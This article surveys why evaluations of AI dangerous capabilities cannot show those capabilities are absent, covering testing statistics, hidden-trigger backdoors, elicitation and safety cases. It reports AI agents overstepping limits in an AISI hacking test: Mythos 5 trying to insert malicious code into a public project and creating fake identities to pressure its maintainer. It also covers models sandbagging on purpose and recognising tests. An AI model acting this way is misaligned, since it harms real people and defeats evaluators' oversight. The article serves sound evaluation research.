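# Why AI evaluations can show dangerous capabilities are present but cannot show they are absent

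## How much a finite number of clean tests can show

AI developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon. If a model does something dangerous in a test (a positive result), it can do it. If it does not (a negative result), it may still have the ability, because the evaluator ran too few tests or because the tests did not bring the ability out.

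Suppose an evaluator runs n tests on a model, counts any harmful response as a failure and sees none, and that the model fails each test independently with the same probability p. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

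Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 medical journal article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before testing.

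AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the rule puts its failure rate below about 0.6%. A model at that limit would fail about 5,800 times in a million uses. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean tests, and the one-in-a-billion standard of some other industries would require about three billion. The table below, with figures from Kaur, gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes every test.

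| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

### Independent tests and realistic inputs

These figures are the best case, because they take for granted that the tests are independent and that the test inputs resemble real use.

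Benchmark authors often write prompts from a modest number of templates and then vary the wording. A model that refuses one version will tend to refuse its siblings, so ten paraphrases hold much less information than ten unrelated requests. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If AdvBench had that structure, its 520 prompts would be worth about 153, and the bound would rise from 0.6% to roughly 2%. (The correction is approximate, but the direction is not in doubt.)

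Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a related confusion. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted harmful cases by prompt, so outsiders cannot work out the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

The second assumption, that test inputs match the inputs users send, is harder to satisfy. A clean run on one mixture of inputs does not limit the failure rate on a different mixture, since all the failures could occur on inputs that the test almost never includes and users send constantly. Kaur used two measures of text similarity to compare the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.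 This is limited evidence of a mismatch, because the queries came from ordinary chat, whereas the benchmarks are supposed to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### How far a clean run should move belief

Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security firm APIsec, also asks how much a clean run should change an evaluator's mind. The algebra is elementary and easy to check. Take two hypotheses: the model fails at an unacceptable rate p_u, or at an acceptable rate p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio for a clean run, meaning its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, is

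Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

If the ratio were 1, the evaluator would learn nothing from the run. For 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

Suppose the evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials and requires only that a clean run halve the odds of the worse hypothesis. The same formula then gives a boundary for p_u of ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. For any harm rarer than that, no fixed set of prompts within the limit can meet even this lenient standard. If the evaluator wants the odds to fall a hundredfold, the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000. The choice of a halved rate for comparison matters less, since comparing against a model that never fails only lowers the boundary to 0.7 in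 100,000. The 100,000-trial limit is a practical one, and running ten times as many trials would lower the boundary tenfold. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

Kaur audited eight public test suites against this standard, the largest with 2,100 items. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the model's failure rate is 1 in 100, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. Comparing two models is harder still. If one model fails 1 time in 100 and another fails half as often, the suites had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. The audit assumed these failure rates instead of measuring them, and the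 suites do not all test the same thing (one measures whether models refuse harmless requests). It is therefore a check on sample sizes and provides little evidence about the quality of the tests.

Kaur also uses the analysis to argue that a run with no failures is informative, contrary to the slogan that only failures are. With 520 prompts, a run with no failures and a single observed failure are equally strong evidence when the suspected rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. For more common harms, the run with no failures is stronger evidence. At a suspected rate of 1 in 100, it provides 3.8 bits of evidence, compared with 2.8 for one failure, where each bit doubles or halves the odds.

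At a failure rate of 1 in 100, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a single failure, like a clean result, suggests that the model is the safer one. Kaur notes that a single failure counts against the model only when the rate is below twice the crossing rate. On a benchmark of this size, a single failure therefore both counts against the model and is outweighed by a clean result only in the narrow range from about 1.3 to 2.7 in 1,000. The correction to the slogan is right, but it applies to frequent harms.

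This correction also concerns how often a model fails. On the separate question of whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one positive result is still far stronger evidence than a clean run. If an evaluator reproduces a dangerous output, and the method has a false-positive probability ε, the likelihood ratio in favour of the capability is 1/ε. A clean run, however many prompts it contains, leaves the ratio close to 1 if the output is rare enough. Someone planning real harm may need to succeed only once, so for dangerous capabilities, whether the model can produce the output will often matter more than how often it does.

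Besides running more prompts, an evaluator can get more evidence by raising the detection probability, the chance that a test would reveal a capability the model has. One way is red-teaming, a search by people or programs for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled red-teaming campaign elicits harmful behavior from an unsafe model nine times in ten and from an acceptable one only one time in ten. A single clean campaign then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean fixed prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many questions the tester asks. To measure the detection probability, the evaluator has to try the method on a model known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a check. If the model under test is sandbagging (underperforming deliberately), the figure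 from the reference model will be too high.

### Triggers that testers rarely hit

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out the worst case of a mismatch between testing and use. The model in this analysis has a hidden internal switch. While the switch is off, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model. Certain inputs turn the switch on, and the model then does harm. These inputs make up a small share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in real use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then driven where it snows on nearly every trip.

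By the rule of three again, an evaluator who draws test inputs at random needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that makes up 1 in 1,000 test inputs. With far fewer queries, the safe and the unsafe model will almost always produce identical test results, and no statistical method can tell them apart. The error in the estimated risk then grows with δ, the trigger's share of inputs in real use.

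In the worst case, a black-box evaluator, who sees only inputs and outputs, does no better by choosing each question in light of earlier answers. Srivastava uses a random function to scatter the triggers over the possible inputs, so earlier answers give no clue to where the next trigger lies. Every query, however it is chosen, then has the same probability ε of finding one.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because triggers scattered like that are on average just as rare in use as in testing, and the guaranteed error shrinks as they become rarer. Srivastava needs cryptography to get triggers that an adaptive tester cannot find but that appear often in use. Someone in the deployment environment holds a secret key for constructing triggering inputs, and a tester without the key would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof also requires that the tester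 be unable to compute the check that the model runs internally. A trigger such as snow requires no key, so a tester who thinks of it can drive in it.

So the theorem rules out a general guarantee from black-box testing. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such models, as Srivastava acknowledges. It also relies on the very strong assumption that the model leaves no trace while the switch is off.

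An evaluator with access to the model's internals can use a probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the switch is on. The number of samples needed then depends on the probe's accuracy and the precision the evaluator wants, rather than on how rarely the test set hits the trigger. But the evaluator must know the probe's error rates, and measuring those requires examples with the switch on. The method also needs samples from real use, and an evaluator who had those and could score the outputs might average the harm over them instead. The exact sample size that Srivastava derives is not reliable in general, because its correction for false alarms holds only when the probe fires on half of all inputs.

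### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

When nobody can run enough tests, a small number may still reveal a trend. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that language models answer somewhat randomly. A query that a model refuses the first time may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a given query draws a harmful answer its elicitation probability. This probability can be well above zero even when a single test produces no harmful answer.

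Jones and colleagues take the ten evaluation queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. By fitting this line and extending it, they can estimate from 1,000 queries how likely the worst query in 100,000 would be to elicit the dangerous behavior.

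They tried this on requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling real answers takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time in predicting when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

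The forecasts depend on two assumptions: that test queries and real queries come from the same mixture, and that users do not adapt to the model's refusals. The longest forecast spans three orders of magnitude, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. The method also needs small probabilities to extrapolate from, and a model with a perfectly hidden switch would produce none.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do without the fixed-sentence shortcut in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it answers harmfully more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a harm probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

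Angell and colleagues' results also show that a single clean answer is weak evidence that a model will not respond harmfully. They tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced at least one harmful response. Innocent rewording also made a difference. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. The method measures this probability very precisely for a given question, but it doesn't determine which questions to ask. It also needs the model's weights and an automated judge, which can make mistakes, and the researchers have tried it only on single questions to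 models that do not reason at length.

*RareTrap*, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), does not require access to a model's weights, but its estimates for ten open-weight and two frontier models varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution.

OpenAI addresses that problem by taking prompts from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half after release, and for which a comparison was possible, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its predictions of the rates themselves were, on average, no more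 accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used the browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search, which was 21 times more common than predicted. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers may be able to fix.

Sample size is harder to fix. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; by the formula above, the chance is about 10%. Old conversations also cannot test a tool or ability that only the new model has. This gap is especially serious for dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator is worried about new abilities.

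### Looking for abilities nobody thought to test

Most of these methods start from a known behaviour. OpenAI's simulation is a partial exception, because Williams and colleagues also searched the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. In hindsight, that search would have caught the calculator habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But it can find only behaviour that past users' requests bring out. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) look for unknown abilities and failures by having one model invent tasks for another. The "scientist" model sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task with a scoring rule. It discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones, and otherwise tests the "subject" model on it. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new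 tasks in 25 clusters. Human raters judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid.

The search was still finding new tasks when it stopped. About 20% of proposals were new at the end, not far below the 27% average for the whole run, and Lu and colleagues conclude that they had not fully uncovered what GPT-4o could do. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist turned up 2,873 tasks, some in areas that GPT-4o had never proposed, so the results depend on which model proposes the tasks. The search covered only single exchanges in text, and the automatic scoring was least reliable on the hardest tasks, where reliability matters most. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to existing tests, not a replacement.

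In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) take a different approach that comes closer to an argument for absence. They rate how demanding each test question is on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a task demands level 4 on a scale and the model's ability is level 2, an evaluator has a reason to expect the model to fail the task without running it.

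The researchers built profiles for 15 models from 16,108 questions and trained a predictor to tell from a question's demands whether a model would answer correctly. They scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after the work was published in *Nature*, reports a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest number in the 2025 version is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar kinds of question, which falls to 0.83 on new benchmarks.

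For dangerous capabilities, the scales are weakest at the top. Zhou and colleagues had very few questions at the highest level, and the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, still had a fair chance of answering them correctly. The test therefore couldn't find the limit of those models' abilities, and newer models will have made this problem worse. Predictions for o1 also worsened more than most on new benchmarks, dropping from 0.85 to 0.71. The scales leave out a model's inclinations and anything specific to safety, and the questions cover only some of the possible combinations of demands. A profile can support a claim that a model is unable to do something only if the questions are hard enough for the model to fail.

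## Why a model may fail a test of something it can do

Even a hard test can miss an ability, because a model can fail a question that it would answer correctly with better tools, more time or some extra training. Evaluators use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests give lower bounds on a model's abilities, not upper bounds, because elicitation is never certain to be complete. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, the evaluator has no principled way to tell whether it would have succeeded with a different prompt, tool or round of training. A model may also pick up a missing skill from information it finds while working, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might still complete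 the whole task.

Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023–24. They report that on a test of buffer overflows, flaws that let an overlong input overwrite neighbouring memory, the model went from exploiting 5% of the flaws to 71% with better tools, and to 100% with repeated attempts. The original sources support these numbers, but the 5% is an average score, not a share of flaws exploited. The test is part of Meta's benchmark *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), in which a model earns half credit for overwriting the memory at all and full credit for writing the right value.

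Meta's test showed the model a program's source code and required it to reply with only an input string, so it could not reason in writing. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, let it reason, gave it a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter, and allowed up to 16 steps. The model's score rose to 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this ability. With the original prompt, 20 attempts raised the score only to 0.20, all of it from partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected it to level off at around 0.5. An evaluator who saw that plateau could easily have mistaken it for the limit of the model's ability.

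The wording of the prompt also affected scores. When the researchers added one sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

Buffer overflows were a favourable case, though. On harder memory-corruption tests, after the researchers removed an unintended easy solution, the tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 0.26 to 0.32 on one attempt, and from 0.32 to 0.55 over 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand cautioned that isolated puzzles, each guaranteed to contain a flaw, are very different from real security research.

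### How much computing the test allows

Evaluators also fail to draw out a model's full ability when they stop it too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, using models released up to April 2026. They measured computing in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. For the five benchmarks in the table, they raised the token budget above the usual level and allowed models to summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and to submit answers repeatedly.

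| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
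| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The software gains were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

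The clearest sign that tests stop models too early came from hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks of this kind.

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the estimate on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The gap is so large because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore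 cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

These curves partly answer Barnett and Thiergart. If a model's score stops rising while its budget grows tenfold, that is some evidence of a real limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model AISI tried on the simulated attack, levelled off this way, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. But a plateau is evidence only about the method that produced it. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget, yet the share of runs with an above-median answer was 14 points higher when the researchers counted each run's best submission instead of its first.

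That gain depends on knowing which submission was best, since the models often made a good answer worse by revising it. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit works, but someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to find out. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, so a small computing budget is probably more misleading in tests of hacking than in tests of biological advice.

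### Attackers and models acting on their own

How much under-elicitation matters depends on the risk. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse, evaluators have to consider only what people can get the model to do. If skilled evaluators cannot make it do something dangerous, less skilled attackers probably can't either. Evaluators may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model that do not refuse requests and permission to train it further.

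Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief steals them. A well-funded state might match the evaluators anyway. Some elicitation also depends more on money than on skill. AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular expertise from the operator. As the price of tokens falls, more attackers will afford token budgets that the original evaluators could not.

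Testers who are better than human attackers at bringing out a model's abilities may still miss some that the model could use on its own. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no human had found a way to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart therefore think that testing can in principle settle questions of misuse, given enough effort and good security, but not questions about autonomous models.

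OpenAI tried the misuse comparison in 2025, before it published the weights of its model gpt-oss. A developer cannot recall published weights, and anyone can retrain them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking.

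The version of the model meant for release scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model did better than human experts on those questions. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. Having many copies of the model vote on the answer did not help on the two biology tests where the researchers tried it.

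The retrained model was weaker overall than OpenAI's o3 on the company's own tests, and about level with it on four outside biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability, and the comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. This comparison is far better evidence than a score from the unmodified model, particularly because few attackers would have had OpenAI's training methods. But it relies on the judgment about o3, so anything the tests of o3 missed could be missed here too. OpenAI also could not try methods that nobody had invented yet, and attackers will be able to apply those to the published weights for years.

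### Models that underperform deliberately

A model might score poorly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. It could have a reason to if a low score led its developers to guard it less closely. To sandbag only on tests, the model has to recognise them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that models now tell tests from real use more often than before. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, made a similar observation in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. However, a model that recognises a test may still do its best.

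*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined whether evaluators could catch a model that was holding back. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. A blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate the models, without being told which were which.

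In this first phase the blue team could not train the models, and it judged only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it was confident was fit to deploy was a sandbagger. Trying different prompts misled the team most, because harmless models also improved under some of them, including prompts unrelated to the task.

A probe for deception did flag the sandbagging model that the team missed. But probes also fired on harmless habits such as using double negatives. The team could not establish how far to trust the probes, and Srivastava's analysis gives reason to expect this difficulty with error rates.

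The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the full performance of the sandbagger it had missed. The same method worked on the other sandbagger, but the blue team ran out of time to try it, so the researchers found this out only after the game. The blue team finished with two correct out of five.

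The method also produced false positives. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team kept suspecting it. Even for a real sandbagger, the gain from training was a poor measure of what it had been hiding. Training raised the second sandbagger's score on hacking puzzles by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13.

This is a serious defect in a method for detecting sandbagging, but it matters less for measuring what the model can do. If training on one worked example brings a model to a dangerous level, the model was already close to that level, whether it was hiding the ability or had never learned the format of the task. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it does not reliably identify which models are sandbagging.

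Such training needs correct examples of the task being tested. Training on other tasks restored the performance of the model that underperformed across many tasks, but barely helped the one that underperformed only on hacking puzzles. In the game, the demonstrations came from a stronger model. Evaluators of the strongest model would have to get them from human experts, and even experts can't do some tasks. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that discovers a type of security flaw unknown to humans, for which evaluators would have no examples to train on.

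The game may also overstate how easily training removes sandbagging. A model trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms for its own reasons. Both sandbagging models in the main game also came from the same original model. Detection could be easier in practice than in the game, because the red team trained its models to underperform without writing out any reasoning about it, which left nothing for a monitor to read. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, counting those in a practice round, so they could not estimate how likely any of the methods was to detect sandbagging.

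### Time, access and containment

Better elicitation takes time and access, and outside testers are short of both. Some told Axios they were getting days with a new model before release, where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. Yet five runs at each of AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per run, could use nearly 18 billion tokens for a single model.

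Realistic test material is expensive too. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said one client wanted a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Developers also give testers access voluntarily, and Chan said testers therefore have to stay on good terms with them.

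Strong elicitation can itself be hazardous. For its hacking tests, AISI gave models open internet access, which a real attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026, in 10 of 122 runs. The actions were aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

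In some runs, faulty instructions led the agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because agents in other runs did so even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model can therefore behave worse, as well as better, when it thinks it is being tested. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

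AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, changed how it designs them, and resumed most of its testing. The tighter controls may weaken some negative results, because a model that fails a task with restricted internet access might succeed for an attacker without that restriction.

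## How developers argue that a capability is absent

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even though no test can prove that it lacks a dangerous ability. Most rely on an inability argument, the claim that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards in place. Developers often leave this argument implicit in their test results. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) writes it out for cyberattacks as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries use similar documents.

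### From a risk to a test result

The developer starts with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. Because nobody can safely test a real attack, the developer chooses proxy tasks that are safer or cheaper to run and decides how to test the AI model on them. If the AI model scores below a chosen level, the developer concludes that it could not enable the attack.

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
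|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model helps a non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | Puzzles in finding and exploiting software flaws, with pass marks based on how people of each skill level perform | Developers may choose tasks the model does badly, and volunteers may try less hard than real attackers |
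| Test settings | The model alone, the model with human help, or a person using the model | Attackers may use the model in some other way |
| Results | The model scores below the apprentice's level | Elicitation was weak, or the model was sandbagging |

Developers begin with the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This saves a lot of testing, but the ranking is based on what people find difficult, and a model that fails at a task people find easy can still succeed at one they find hard.

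The template has no tests for new kinds of attack, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that withdrawing a model hurts the developer commercially.

Every step has to hold. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false and suggest attaching probabilities in later work. If each of the four steps in the table had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. (A broken step doesn't mean that the model is dangerous, only that the argument has not shown it to be safe.)

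### Brief training and a safety margin

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers can strengthen the inference from "the model failed" to "the model cannot do it". They can carry out the proxy tasks themselves, train the model briefly on records of what they did, and test it again. If the model still fails, a bad prompt or sandbagging becomes a less likely explanation. Clymer and colleagues consider this more reliable than reinforcement learning, which mostly strengthens behaviour the model already produces.

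Training on demonstrations can fail too. The model may be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations do not show, or the examples may be too few or too alike. Clymer and colleagues also say that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training, and that researchers do not yet understand well when the method works.

They also recommend a safety margin, a gap between the ability the tests measured and the level thought dangerous. To measure it, a developer tests the model on easier versions of the harmful task. If the model succeeds only at a much easier version, the developer has room for error and for improvements users make after release.

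Clymer and colleagues give no figure for how wide the gap should be. The AISI results on token budgets suggest it may have to be large. On hacking tasks, a developer who tested the best models with 2.5 million tokens would have needed a sevenfold margin in task length just to allow for an attacker using 50 million.

Clymer and colleagues think the argument that a system lacks dangerous capabilities can be very strong when the system falls far short of them. Hardly anyone would worry about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for example. But they expect the argument to be weak for more powerful systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities.

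### When failing an easy test is good evidence

A developer may learn more from a negative result than from a positive one when testing weaker models. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, uses biological weapons as an example. Anyone making such a weapon has to get laboratory procedures to work, so a model that can't diagnose a failed procedure will probably be of little help. A model that can diagnose it might still be unable to guide a layperson who has never used a pipette.

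This makes failure the informative result, whereas usually it is success. The two patterns are compatible because a model that diagnoses a failed procedure has proved only that it can do that, not that it can help someone build a weapon, which requires more.

Whether the reversed asymmetry holds depends on two probabilities. Let d be the probability that a model capable of the harmful task passes the easy test, and f the probability that a model incapable of the task passes it. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the task by (1 − d)/(1 − f), and a pass multiplies them by d/f. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

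| Situation | d | f | Odds after a failure | Odds after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary skill, strong elicitation | 0.95 | 0.5 | × 0.1 | × 1.9 |
| Weak elicitation | 0.6 | 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 1.2 |
| Most models now pass | 0.95 | 0.9 | × 0.5 | × 1.06 |

In the top row, a failure cuts the odds tenfold, while a pass nearly doubles them. This is Righetti's asymmetry, and it depends on d being close to 1. For that, the test must use strong elicitation and measure a skill that the harmful task requires and that an attacker could get only from the model.

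*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on that family of models, says that poor scores on some of its hacking puzzles rule out a model that could fully automate an attack. A model with poor scores could still give an attacker substantial help, because a person could use it to work faster on parts of the attack that the puzzles leave out.

Righetti's own example shows how easily the elicitation condition can fail. Future House, a company building AI for science, found that models were well below PhD level at diagnosing failed procedures. But as Righetti notes, only the human experts in that study could use tools.

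As models improve, they move toward the bottom row of the table. For instance, once OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss had beaten human experts on written biology questions, those questions could no longer support an inability argument for that model. Righetti feared that models would soon pass every available test while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

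He therefore proposes working backwards from a test whose positive result would persuade people. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a simple laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have AI help and half would have only the internet. He admits that experts might still disagree about whether a 5% success rate was alarming.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

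In 2025 DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a misaligned model used inside the company would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, since ordinary oversight has usually stopped less skilled employees from doing such harm. The other is basic situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. The argument holds if the model lacks either ability.

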